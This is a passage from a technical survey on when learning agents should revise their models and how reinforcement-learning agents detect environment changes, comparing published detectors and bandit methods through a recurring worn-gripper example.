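Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule for when an agent should stop updating its model and choose again. The agent assigns a probability to each of several candidate models but acts only on the most probable one. If that model gave the latest news a probability above a threshold *ε*, the agent updates the model by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the agent returns to its full list, updates the probabilities of all the candidates and adopts the one that is now most probable. Ortoleva's example is an investor who questions an economic model after a financial crisis to which the model had given a very low probability.

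The rule comes from changing the axioms behind Bayes' rule. One of these axioms, dynamic consistency, applies to two plans that differ only in what happens if a certain event occurs. An agent that prefers one plan beforehand must still prefer it after learning that the event has occurred. Dynamic consistency implies Bayes' rule when combined with the standard axioms of expected utility and the requirement that an agent ignore outcomes it has learned are impossible.

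Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with dynamic coherence, which only constrains beliefs that form a cycle. If learning A would make an agent certain of B, learning B would make it certain of C, and learning C would make it certain of A, then the agent must have the same preferences after learning A as after learning C. Ortoleva proves that an agent satisfies this axiom and the other standard ones exactly when it acts as if it followed the threshold rule. If the agent is also dynamically consistent, the threshold is zero. The threshold rule also covers news that had a probability of zero, for which Bayes' rule is undefined.

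Suppose the gripper robot uses this rule with a threshold of 0.01 and a prior probability of wear of 1/1000. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.001 under the sound-pad model, so the robot reconsiders. Wear is now only 11% likely, so it keeps the sound-pad model. After five failures, wear is 76% likely and the robot switches. A rare outcome alone therefore doesn't make the robot switch models, because an alternative must also become more probable than the current model.

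But the rule's behaviour depends on what counts as one piece of news. If each grasp is separate news, a failure has a probability of 0.1, so the robot never reconsiders its model, however many grasps fail. If the news is the exact sequence of outcomes in 100 grasps, its probability is always far below 0.01, so the robot reconsiders every time. It then switches whenever another model becomes even slightly more likely than its current one, and may soon switch back.

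Weinstein similarly objects that, even with a low threshold, it may be certain that some event with a probability below it will occur. The axioms also allow any threshold below 1, and the candidates' probabilities can be chosen so freely that the rule can describe almost any way of revising beliefs. The rule therefore gives little guidance about when a robot should revise.

In Weinstein's own proposal, the agent updates by Bayes' rule but drops its model if a separate test rejects it. The test has at most a probability *α* of ever rejecting a correct model. Departing from Bayes' rule exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein proves that this loss is at most *α* times the largest amount the agent can win or lose on bets made after it switches models. If *α* is 5% and at most $100 is at stake after a switch, the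 guaranteed loss can't exceed $5.

The agent doesn't have to plan every test in advance. When it suspects a pattern, it can decide which future observations would make it reject its model, as long as the probabilities of these rejections add up to no more than *α*. For example, the robot could decide to reject the 0.9 model if at least 18 of the next 100 grasps fail. The probability of at least 18 failures is 1% if the pads are sound, 73% if the success rate has fallen to 0.8, and nearly 100% if it has fallen to 0.5.

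An *α* of 5% allows five such tests. This limit prevents flip-flopping, but a robot that has used all five must keep its model whatever happens next. It could make each test stricter than the last so that it never runs out of tests, but it would then take longer and longer to notice wear.

### Switching only to a better model

Economists have also studied agents that change models only when a rival model does better. In *Simple Forecasts and Paradigm Shifts* (Hong, Stein and Yu, 2007), a company's dividend is the sum of two publicly known quantities, A and B, plus noise, but investors wrongly believe that only one of the two matters. An investor who uses the A model keeps using it until its probability, calculated as if A and B were the only possible models, falls below a threshold such as 5%.

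Hong and colleagues show that investors learn at a rate of (A − B)²/(2 × noise variance), where A and B are the forecasts of two competing models. The same formula applies to a shift in grip force. If the forecasts are similar or the dividends are very noisy, an investor can use the wrong model for a long time. After switching models, investors reinterpret old information they had ignored. The theory predicts that an expensive stock is especially likely to fall sharply after a series of disappointing results, and stock market data supported several of its predictions.

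These investors can't learn that both quantities matter, because they gave that possibility a probability of zero. If they think the world never changes, they eventually become almost certain of one wrong model and stop switching. If they think the world may switch between the two models, they can keep changing their minds forever.

Expecting too much change can also stop an investor from switching models. In Hong and colleagues' updating formula, the probability of a model never falls below the chance that the world changes in each period. So an investor who thinks this chance is 5% or more, and drops a model only when its probability falls below 5%, will never drop it.

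In the experiments in *Weighting Models*, Aina and Schneider (2025) found that the most common way of updating was to give full weight to the model that best fitted the data. Some participants weighted several models, as Bayes' rule requires, but often with systematic bias.

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, asks which wrong models survive this kind of competition. The agent compares its model with a rival by their Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data under the rival divided by their probability under the current model. It switches if this ratio exceeds a threshold greater than 1. Unlike in Ortoleva's rule, improbable data are no reason to reconsider the model if they are just as improbable under the rival.

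In Ba's example, an artist knows that average sales equal (effort + talent) × demand, but is wrong about their own talent and has to infer demand from sales. True talent is 1 and true demand is 2. If the artist believes their talent is 0 and starts with an effort of 1, they infer a demand of 4 and raise their effort to 2. At that effort they infer a demand of 3, so they lower their effort again. No single level of demand fits all the sales, so the artist eventually switches to a correct rival model, however high the threshold for switching.

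An overconfident artist believes their talent is 2, blames poor sales on low demand, and reduces their effort to 0. Average sales are then (0 + 1) × 2 = 2, which is what the artist expects from a talent of 2 and a demand of 1. The false model now predicts sales as well as the true one, so more sales figures can't distinguish the two while effort stays at 0.

Whether the artist gets that far depends on the prior as well as the threshold. Ba proves that the false model can survive against every possible rival only if its prior gives the self-confirming belief, here a demand of 1, a probability greater than 1 divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 20, that probability must exceed 5%. If it does, and the artist makes no effort from the start, the false model gives the sales record more than a twentieth of the probability that the true model gives it, so the Bayes factor never reaches 20.

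A lower threshold makes an agent more likely to abandon a wrong model, but also more likely to abandon a right one by chance. If the agent starts with the true distribution and has one rival, the probability that the Bayes factor in the rival's favor ever exceeds 20 is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality. With ten rivals, this bound rises to 1/2. An earlier version of Ba's paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, shows that an agent may abandon even the true model if the number of rivals is unlimited, because some rival can always overfit the data. An agent that considers more rivals therefore needs a higher threshold to avoid switching back and forth.

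Bayes' rule assumes that the world stays the same, so an agent using it can keep an outdated model after the world changes. The Bayes factor covers the whole record, which makes it as slow as a CUSUM without resets. After 1,000 grasps with sound pads, the robot would need more than 700 with worn ones for the Bayes factor to reach a threshold of 20. Resets would cut this to about six grasps, but a robot with sound pads would then eventually switch by mistake.

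## What should a reinforcement-learning agent monitor?

A reinforcement-learning agent uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The detectors described so far mostly treat data as a stream that actions don't affect. But an agent's actions help determine what it observes next, so its data can change just because it behaves differently.

### Judging each outcome by the action that led to it

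Suppose a gripper with unworn pads succeeds in 85% of fast grasps and 95% of slow ones. A robot that uses each type half the time succeeds in 90% of its grasps. If it switches entirely to fast grasps, its success rate falls to 85%, and a detector that tracks only the overall rate will eventually raise a false alarm. The detector can also miss wear. If wear lowers the two rates to 70% and 90%, and the robot switches to only slow grasps, its overall success rate is still 90%.

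The remedy is to compare each outcome with what the model predicted for that situation and that action. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, then reaches state *s*′ and receives reward *r*, the log-likelihood ratio is

log[*p*₁(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*)/*p*₀(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*)],

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities before and after the change. For the gripper, a failure of either kind adds 0.69, a slow success subtracts 0.05 and a fast success subtracts 0.19. With sound pads the average is negative for both grips, so no mixture of them makes the sum drift upwards. With worn pads and only slow grasps it is +0.021, so a CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 detects the wear after about 330 grasps.

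Even under a fixed policy, an agent's data change as a task progresses. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land by firing its engines. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random faulty step higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. On flights with no fault, one detector reached 0.81 at telling later steps from earlier ones, and five others reached at least 0.64. A craft near the ground behaves differently from one high up. To avoid counting detection of this normal change as success, they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight.

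### Rewards, observations and transitions

An agent could monitor any of several signals:

| Signal | Main advantage | What it tends to miss | Common source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Measures harm to the task directly | Changes that have not yet done harm | Luck, and the agent's own learning |
| Observations | Needs no model of the dynamics | Changes that leave each reading plausible | New behaviour by the agent |
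| Transitions, given state and action | Separates changes in the world from changes in behaviour | Errors that persist from one step to the next | Situations that were rare in training |
| A world model's internal loss | Is already available in the agent | Details that the model does not encode | A model that is still learning |

Reward is often the slowest signal. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid it because many tasks give rewards only after long sequences of actions, and by the time rewards fall, it may be too late to prevent damage. A fall in reward also doesn't show what has changed.

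Monitoring observations alone can work well. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used just two statistics for each sensor: the average of the last ten readings, and how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it. When they corrupted CartPole's observations with noise that lingered from step to step, their detector's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.96. The AUROC of PEDM, an ensemble of neural networks that predicts the next state from the current state and action, was between 0.51 and 0.62. PEDM probably did worse because the transition between two successive readings still looks normal when the same error affects both.

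The ranking reversed under severe changes to how a simulated arm moved. For four of the five changes, PEDM scored at least 0.95 and the simple detector at most 0.72. The policy stayed fixed in these tests, so they don't measure how often new behaviour would cause false alarms.

PEDM also had the best average AUROC in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, at 0.87, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. A detector that used summary statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.84, and an average delay of 49 steps. PEDM's threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out normal transition, so a long series of errors that were all slightly larger than usual could pass without an alarm. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes detectors for judging each step's score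 alone in this way, and uses CUSUM to include the history of scores.

CUSUM helps only if the numbers it adds up carry evidence of the change. The benchmark's own CUSUM had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance.

The hardest fault in the benchmark altered the craft's movement only on steps when its main engine fired. PEDM had the best AUROC, 0.64, but never raised an alarm. The low score is partly due to the measure, which counts every step after the fault begins as faulty. If the engine fires on 30% of steps, a detector that identifies exactly those steps as faulty would score only 0.65. An agent that combined the evidence from those steps could still become certain of the fault.

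### RLCD and MBCD: one model for each version of the world

An early approach was to keep several models of the environment and check which one currently predicts best. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced a method of this kind called RLCD, which tracks how well each model predicts and creates a new one when none does well. It works only if the states and actions are discrete, as on a grid. Hadoux and colleagues later added a CUSUM to it.

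Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to continuous states and actions. Their method, MBCD, has an ensemble of neural networks for each "context", meaning each version of the world it has met. Given a state and an action, the ensemble predicts a normal distribution for the next state and the reward. For every known context *k*, MBCD runs a CUSUM against the current one:

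*Wₖ* ← max(0, *Wₖ* + log[*pₖ*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*)/*p*_current(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*)]).

When one of these sums exceeds the threshold, the agent switches to that context's model and policy. So if a worn gripper gets new pads, the agent could return to the model it used before the wear instead of learning from scratch.

MBCD has no model of a context it has never met. It therefore invents a rival whose prediction misses the actual outcome by *δ* standard deviations in each of the *d* predicted numbers. If *z*₁, …, *z_d* are the current model's errors in standard deviations, the sum for "new context" changes at each step by

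½(*z*₁² + … + *z_d*² − *dδ*²).

This sum rises when the typical error is larger than *δ*. For example, if *δ* is 2 and the model predicts 18 numbers, each off by four standard deviations, one step adds ½ × 18 × (16 − 4) = 108.

Alegre and colleagues set the threshold at 100. For a CUSUM with known distributions, this would allow at most one false alarm in about 10⁴³ steps on average. That guarantee requires the likelihood ratio to average 1 when nothing has changed. The ratio for a new context doesn't, because the distribution assumed for that context changes with each outcome. The more practical danger is that a poorly trained model makes large errors even when the environment hasn't changed, so MBCD starts detection only once the networks in its ensemble largely agree.

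The researchers tested MBCD on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, by breaking joints, adding wind and changing the target speed. MBCD detected the broken joints and new target speeds within a few steps. After training, it earned nearly as much reward as an agent that was told of every change immediately, even when the context changed every 25 steps.

But MBCD never created a separate model for wind. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind hardly changed the robot's movements, so one policy worked well in both conditions. Missing the change was therefore harmless here. However, MBCD trains its current model on everything it observes until an alarm, so it can also absorb a harmful change that is too small to trigger one.

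### RIQN: predicting each sensor from its past

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) trained networks to predict each sensor's next reading from earlier readings. Their method, RIQN, predicts a distribution instead of a single value. It draws 40 samples from an ensemble of five networks, averages their distances from the actual reading, and feeds the result to a CUSUM.

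RIQN doesn't use the agent's actions as an input. This matters little while the policy is fixed, because past readings then largely determine the next action. If the agent keeps learning, its new behaviour could make RIQN's predictions wrong even if the environment hasn't changed.

The tests covered seven simulated environments, with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity. For sensor faults, RIQN's AUROC was at least 0.97 in six of the seven environments. For changed dynamics, it was between 0.78 and 0.87. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one helped detect slow sensor drift, but usually made sudden sensor faults harder to detect.

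RIQN's average detection delays ranged from 2.6 to 7.3 steps, but it also raised alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps. A detector that fired at random on 10% of steps would take only ten steps on average to "detect" a change. Danesh and Fern say false alarms must become orders of magnitude rarer before such a detector is practical.

### An inequality in place of a threshold

RIQN also needs a threshold, and choosing one requires some idea of how large the changes will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues derived a rule that has no threshold to tune. They built it on DreamerV2, a world model that summarizes each camera image *x* as a compact code *z*. DreamerV2 predicts a distribution for the code from the history *h* of earlier images and actions, then updates that distribution once it has the image. The Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the updated distribution from the predicted one.

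To decide how much surprise is too much, the method runs the model again with an empty history, *h*₀. This gives a distribution based on the image alone, *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*), and one based on neither, *p*(*z* | *h*₀). If *Q* is the full distribution, *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*), the image's usefulness is the difference between two cross-entropies:

H[*Q*, *p*(*z* | *h*₀)] − H[*Q*, *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*)].

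A cross-entropy is the entropy of *Q* plus a KL divergence. The entropy is the same in both terms and cancels, leaving a difference between two KL divergences. The method considers an image normal as long as the surprise is no greater than this difference:

KL[*Q* ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*)] ≤ KL[*Q* ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀)] − KL[*Q* ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*)].

In a familiar world, the history predicts the code well, so the left side is small. The image alone is informative, so the right side is large. After a novelty, the history predicts the wrong code and the left side grows. An unfamiliar image may also mislead the model, which shrinks the right side. If the right side becomes negative, an alarm is certain, because the left side is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

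Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in three sets of environments: MiniGrid, which consists of simple grid puzzles, Atari video games, and the DeepMind Control suite of simulated bodies. They then changed the environments and compared the rule with RIQN. The table shows some of the average delays:

| Environment | Change | Delay with the inequality (steps) | Delay with RIQN (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
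| MiniGrid | Movement actions reversed | 0 | 2.3 |
| Atari *Freeway* | Cars become invisible | 0 | 2.9 |
| Atari *Boxing* | One of the player's arms stops working | 53 | 348 |
| Atari *Seaquest* | Gravity gradually strengthens | 46 | 157 |
| Control suite, Walker | Longer thighs | 0 | 8 |
| Control suite, CartPole | Heavier pole | 52 | 6 |
| Control suite, Quadruped | Much stiffer joints | 113 | 103 |

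The inequality's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's was 52% in MiniGrid, between 17% and 43% in the Atari games, and as high as 68% in CartPole. RIQN's faster detection of the heavier pole therefore means little. The inequality did poorly at detecting the Quadruped's stiffer joints, with an AUROC of 0.51 and a delay of 113 steps, about as long as a detector firing at random on 1% of steps would take.

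Some alarms came from gaps in the agent's experience. One MiniGrid agent always walked through a door from left to right, so its world model had no training data on the back of the door. When the researchers disabled the goal, the detector often reacted to the door instead. The detector's accuracy rose from 49% to 91% after they trained the agent from both sides of the door.

### Does the inequality escape the trade-off?

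The gripper example shows how the inequality behaves when the world is random. Suppose the code records only whether the gripper is holding a part, and the camera shows this clearly. The model gives success a probability of 0.9 based on the history, and 0.5 with no information.

After a success, the left side is −log 0.9 = 0.11 and the right side is −log 0.5 = 0.69, so there is no alarm. After a failure, the left side is −log 0.1 = 2.30 and the right side is still 0.69, so a sound gripper would trigger a false alarm at every failure, on average once every ten grasps.

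The same reasoning applies more generally. If all four distributions came from one exact Bayesian model, and the code contained everything relevant about the image, the inequality would reduce to

*p*(*x* | *h*) ≥ *p*(*x*).

The alarm would go off whenever the image was less probable given the history than without it. This is a likelihood-ratio test of a single observation, with the threshold on the log ratio fixed at zero. The rule is therefore still one point on the trade-off between false alarms and delay, as Shewhart's chart is with limits at three standard deviations, but it gives the user no way to choose another.

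That point suits worlds that the agent can predict almost perfectly, as in many of these games. The formal guarantee in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* requires such predictability, with zero surprise in the unchanged world. But a sound gripper produces an average surprise of 0.33 even with a perfect model. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality can fail without novelty, and call it an approximation rather than a strict guarantee.

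A robot that faces real randomness could still use the difference between the two sides as a score. It could add up the scores in a CUSUM and calibrate the threshold on episodes from before any change, but it would again have to choose a threshold.

### Adding up a world model's own errors

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, used the cumulative approach with DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2. The detector monitors the dynamics loss, the part of the training loss that measures how far the model's predicted codes are from the updated ones. Yang also tried measuring surprise on each new transition, but found the signal too weak and noisy to trigger alarms reliably.

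The loss falls as the agent learns, so the detector standardizes it against a rolling baseline of the last 100 readings. If *z* is the standardized loss, the statistic is

*S* ← max(0, *S* + *z* − 0.5),

and an alarm goes off when *S* exceeds 8. The 0.5 is the slack, which makes the sum drift downwards when nothing has changed. Like any rolling baseline, this one would also absorb slow wear.

Yang trained a simulated two-legged walker, then doubled gravity. In three runs, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames later, with no earlier false alarm. It takes one reading every 100 frames, so it needed 2 to 10 readings. If the detector's sum starts at zero, the loss must average about 4.5 standard deviations above its baseline to trigger an alarm at the second reading.

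The false-alarm rate is much less certain. If readings were independent and normally distributed, these settings would give a false alarm about once in 19,000 readings, or 1.9 million frames. But Yang smooths the loss slightly, which makes neighbouring readings more similar and false alarms more common. The three runs had no false alarms before the change, but if they followed the experiment's usual schedule, they contained only about 1,000 usable readings in that period. That result is compatible with a mean time to false alarm as low as 34,000 frames.

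After an alarm, the agent keeps only the latest 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 stored transitions and continues training. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after gravity doubled, an agent that discarded old data averaged 459 points per episode, while one that kept everything averaged 256. Replacing the dynamics model with a fresh one, roughly as MBCD does, led to a similar score of 441, but performance first fell sharply. In these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the moment of the change. When the detector triggered it instead, discarding old data still scored higher than keeping everything.

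Discarding data hurt when the change was milder, because much of the old experience was still useful. After gravity rose by half instead of doubling, the agent that kept its data recovered to about 900 points, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. A false alarm would be at least as wasteful, because all the discarded data would still be valid. An agent therefore needs to estimate the size of a change before deciding how much data to discard.

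These results come from one task, and all three runs began from the same trained agent, so they show little about how the method would work on other bodies or after a different training history. Yang tested detection and response together only for doubled gravity, though discarding data also helped after a simulated loss of motor strength.

### When teammates are learning too

When several agents are learning, one agent's environment can change even if the physics and rewards stay the same. Suppose one robot hands parts to another, which is still learning how to take them. If the second robot tries a new approach, more handovers fail, which can look to the first robot like worn gripper pads.

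In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) looked for changes in the reward shared by two agents. One agent saw the colour of a target and sent a message, and the other had to move to the target. Both learned throughout 40,000 episodes. Halfway through, the researchers changed which location earned the reward.

They compared three detectors, each of which used the same statistical test to compare recent values with slightly older ones. The first tested the total reward of each episode, and the second tested its average over eight episodes. The third, their own method, tested how much that average had been varying. Each figure is an average over three runs, except where noted:

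| Signal tested | Delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 18,424 in one run, no alarm in two | 0 |
| Average over eight episodes | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of that average | 251 | 11 |

The second detector had the shortest delay, 104 episodes, but this is no evidence that it detected the change, because it had raised a false alarm every 67 episodes beforehand. Its test treats neighbouring averages as independent, although they share seven of their eight episodes. The third detector's false alarms were about 1,900 episodes apart, so the chance of one within 251 episodes was only about one in eight.

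Some of the 11 early alarms may have been correct. Both agents were learning before the change, and a sudden improvement by one would have been a real change for the other. An agent can't tell from the shared reward whether the other agent improved or the task changed.

The first robot can distinguish a change in the second robot's behavior from worn pads if its predictions take the second robot's actions into account. Suppose its model predicts the result of a handover from both robots' movements. A new approach by the second robot changes the model's inputs but not the probability of success for given inputs, whereas worn pads lower that probability. This requires the first robot to observe what the second does and to have seen enough similar movements before to know how often they succeed.

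## Can an agent miss a change because of how it acts?

An agent's actions determine which parts of the world it observes. Suppose a warehouse robot has a gripper and a suction cup, and it currently handles only parts that suit the suction cup. While the gripper is idle, its rubber pads harden with age and its success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This doesn't change the robot's record of successes and failures, so it can't discover the problem until it uses the gripper.

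Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant under a policy if the policy would produce the same data with the same probabilities whether or not the change had happened.

### Changes that leave no evidence

The probability of a record is the product of the probability of each action under the policy and the probability of each response from the world. The policy is the same before and after the change. If the world has changed only in how it responds to actions the policy never takes, the probability of each recorded response is also the same. Every log-likelihood ratio is then zero, and so is the KL divergence.

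A CUSUM would stay at zero forever, and no other statistic of the same data would do better, because any detector is equally likely to raise an alarm with or without the change. The overconfident artist described earlier was in a similar position, because the true and false models predicted the same sales when the artist made no effort.

Nguyen and Huynh give the example of a machine with several motors, in which a fault multiplies one motor's commands by a factor below 1. If the policy always sends that motor a command of zero, the fault has no effect, but a later task that needs the motor may fail.

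A robot that uses its gripper only occasionally can still detect the change, but slowly. If it uses the gripper for 1% of grasps, each grasp provides an average of 0.005 units of evidence instead of 0.511. A CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 then takes about 1,350 grasps to detect the hardened pads instead of 14.

### Testing an idle motor

Nguyen and Huynh's method, EG-MPT, lets a robot make a few test movements to find a dormant fault before it learns what its next task is. Each movement in the method's library exercises one motor. For each test, a model predicts how the body will move if the motor is sound and how it will move if the motor has a typical fault. The method subtracts the first prediction from the actual movement and measures how well the remainder matches the predicted effect of the fault. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each motor has failed.

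To choose the next test, the method calculates how much each test is expected to reduce the risk of acting on a wrong diagnosis, and divides this by the test's cost. The risk depends partly on which motors future tasks are likely to need, so the robot has little reason to test a motor that is almost certainly working or that hardly any task would use.

Once the robot has located a fault, it estimates how much of the motor's strength remains and increases its commands to compensate. If a cautious estimate of its performance on the new task is still too low, the robot uses a fallback policy.

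The table shows the percentage of faults detected in six simulated bodies:

| Body | Random tests | Best rival method | EG-MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Hopper | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Swimmer | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Walker2d | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |

Choosing tests carefully matters most when random tests rarely find the fault, as in Ant and HalfCheetah. But EG-MPT missed five out of six faults in Humanoid. These results come only from trials with a fault, so they don't measure how often EG-MPT raises false alarms.

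EG-MPT's advantage in later tasks was greatest for severe faults. When a motor kept only 20% of its strength, EG-MPT's average return was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the best rival. In two other simulators, EG-MPT did no better than the best rivals when the motor kept 70% of its strength, because the effect of such a mild fault on a test movement was hard to distinguish from noise.

### The hot stove effect

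An agent can also stop using a good option after bad luck and never gather the evidence that would correct its mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose the robot knows that its suction cup succeeds 80% of the time. It tries its gripper five times and abandons it if two or more grasps fail, because its observed success rate is then below 80%. If the gripper's true success rate is 90%, the robot has an 8% chance of abandoning the better tool. It will then use only the suction cup, so it will never discover its mistake.

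The robot soon corrects the opposite mistake. If the gripper's true success rate is 0.7, it has a 53% chance of passing the same trial. But the robot then keeps using the gripper and soon learns from the extra grasps that it is worse than the suction cup.

Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options, even in a learner with no dislike of risk. Slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias but also makes the learner more likely to stay with an option that really is bad.

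The bias can occur even if the learner never completely abandons an option. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option with normally distributed payoffs that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average payoff is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Across learners, the average payoff over all tries has a mean of −0.141, and it is negative for 58.7% of them.

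This happens because later payoffs dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average 1, the ten later ones bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, the single extra payoff raises the expected final average only to −2/3.

Bayes' rule doesn't fully remove the problem. Denrell proves that the beliefs of Bayesian learners are right on average, because the learners allow for sample size. But if payoffs and the prior are normally distributed, and learners take more samples of options that start well, most learners still end up with an estimate below the prior average, balanced by a minority with high estimates.

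An agent in a changing world can miss a change even after making a correct decision. Suppose a robot's gripper pads are worn, and it rightly switches to its suction cup. A technician then fits new pads without telling the robot. Because the robot now uses only the suction cup, it would notice if the cup got worse but can't notice that the gripper has improved.

### How many forced trials are worth making?

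Statisticians study this problem with bandits, the repeated choices described earlier. If the options' payoffs can change, one solution is forced exploration, in which the agent spends a fixed share of its steps trying options regardless of how good they seem.

If an agent spends a share *ε* of its steps on forced trials and divides them equally among *K* options, each option gets a forced trial every *K*/*ε* steps on average. A detector that needs *n* trials of an option to detect a change therefore takes about *nK*/*ε* steps, even if the agent would otherwise never choose that option.

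The robot has only one idle tool, so all of its forced trials can go to the gripper. With worn pads, each trial loses an average of 0.3 parts, because the gripper succeeds half of the time and the suction cup 80% of the time. Once the gripper has new pads and succeeds 90% of the time, each grasp with the suction cup loses 0.1 parts. The KL divergence is 0.368 per trial, so by the log-over-KL limit a threshold of 6.9 takes about 19 trials to reach. Suppose the technician replaces the pads after 10,000 grasps:

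| Share of forced trials | Parts lost to trials before the repair | Delay after the repair (grasps) | Parts lost during the delay | Total parts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 | 3,750 | 375 | 390 |
| 2.5% | 75 | 750 | 75 | 150 |
| 10% | 300 | 190 | 19 | 319 |

The loss from trials is proportional to the share of grasps spent on them, and the loss from delay is inversely proportional to that share, so the total is smallest when the two losses are equal. The best share is inversely proportional to the square root of the time between changes. If the technician came after a million grasps instead of 10,000, the best share would be a tenth as large, at 0.25%.

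### Choosing what to observe

Forced trials spread an agent's attention evenly, but some actions provide far more evidence than others. In *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021) study an agent that chooses one sensing action at each step and sees only its result, like a surveillance camera that can point at only one place at a time. They show that the shortest possible delay in detecting a change depends on the largest KL divergence available from any single action.

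In the previous section's example, a CUSUM needed about 330 slow grasps to detect worn pads. Fast grasps fail more often, but wear affects them more (a KL divergence of 0.072 instead of 0.021), so about 96 of them would be enough.

An agent often doesn't know which action is most informative, because that depends on what has changed. Gopalan and colleagues' method, *ε*-GCD, takes a random action on a fraction *ε* of steps and uses the results to estimate which change is most likely. On the other steps, it takes the action that would be most informative if that estimate were right.

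They tested it on networks in which a change affected one location. An agent that knew what to look for needed about 30 steps to detect the change, whatever the size of the network. With 10 locations, *ε*-GCD took 112 steps on average and random sensing took 306. With 25 locations, they took 253 and 764. *ε*-GCD therefore spent most of its time finding out where to look, although it was about three times as fast as random sensing.

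Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, criticize the theory behind this method. Its upper bound on the delay is more than 160 times its lower bound, so the bounds do little to narrow down the actual delay. Its limit on false alarms covers only a fixed initial period, so a detector could satisfy it by always raising an alarm as soon as that period ended.

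Veeravalli and colleagues' method estimates the change from only a window of recent observations, because a long record from before the change would distort the estimate. As the allowed false-alarm rate falls, the method also makes forced trials a smaller share of all steps. They prove that when false alarms are rare, its detection delay approaches that of an agent that knew the best action from the start.

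Both theories assume that, for each possible change, at least one available action reveals it. If the robot could use only the suction cup, no sensing strategy could detect worn gripper pads.

### MASTER: a change test that can't fire

An agent can also monitor its rewards and restart its learning when they no longer match what it expects. In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published MASTER, which adds such tests to almost any learning algorithm designed for an unchanging world. An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with always making the best choice at the time. Their theorem states that MASTER's regret grows at the slowest possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, even without information about how often the world changes.

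Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the constants that such statements leave out. MASTER's two tests compare average rewards with the algorithm's estimates of the reward it could get. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1. In a run of *T* steps, the thresholds are never lower than

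*c* × (log₂ *T* + 1) × log(*T*/*δ*)/√*T*,

where *c* is 54 for one test and 18 for the other, and *δ* is a permitted probability of error. For 100,000 steps, the thresholds are at least 34.6 and 11.5, even with *δ* set to 1. No change in the rewards, however large, could trigger either test.

Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that a run must be at least 1.24 billion steps long for both tests to be able to fire. By the formula, the test with the lower threshold could fire alone from about 80 million steps, but only at the most lenient value of *δ*. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for a bandit with two options, the minimum is 143 billion steps. MASTER's regret guarantee is also uninformative until about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, because until then its bound is higher than the most an agent can lose, which is 1 per step.

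Simulations confirmed the analysis. In bandits with five options and 100,000 steps, MASTER declared no changes in any setting, although there were up to 3,163. It performed about as well as an algorithm that restarted at random on 5% of steps. A detector based on the generalized likelihood ratio, combined with a standard bandit algorithm called UCB, declared on average 83 changes when there were 101, and 9 when there were 10.

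In the same simulations, the detectors that used no forced trials generally lost less reward than one that did, which casts some doubt on forced exploration. UCB may have gathered enough evidence without forced trials, because it already gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried and tries every option again after each restart. But when there were about ten changes, each making the worst option slightly better than the rest, the detectors declared only one to four changes on average, with or without forced trials.

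### DARLING: episodes reserved for testing

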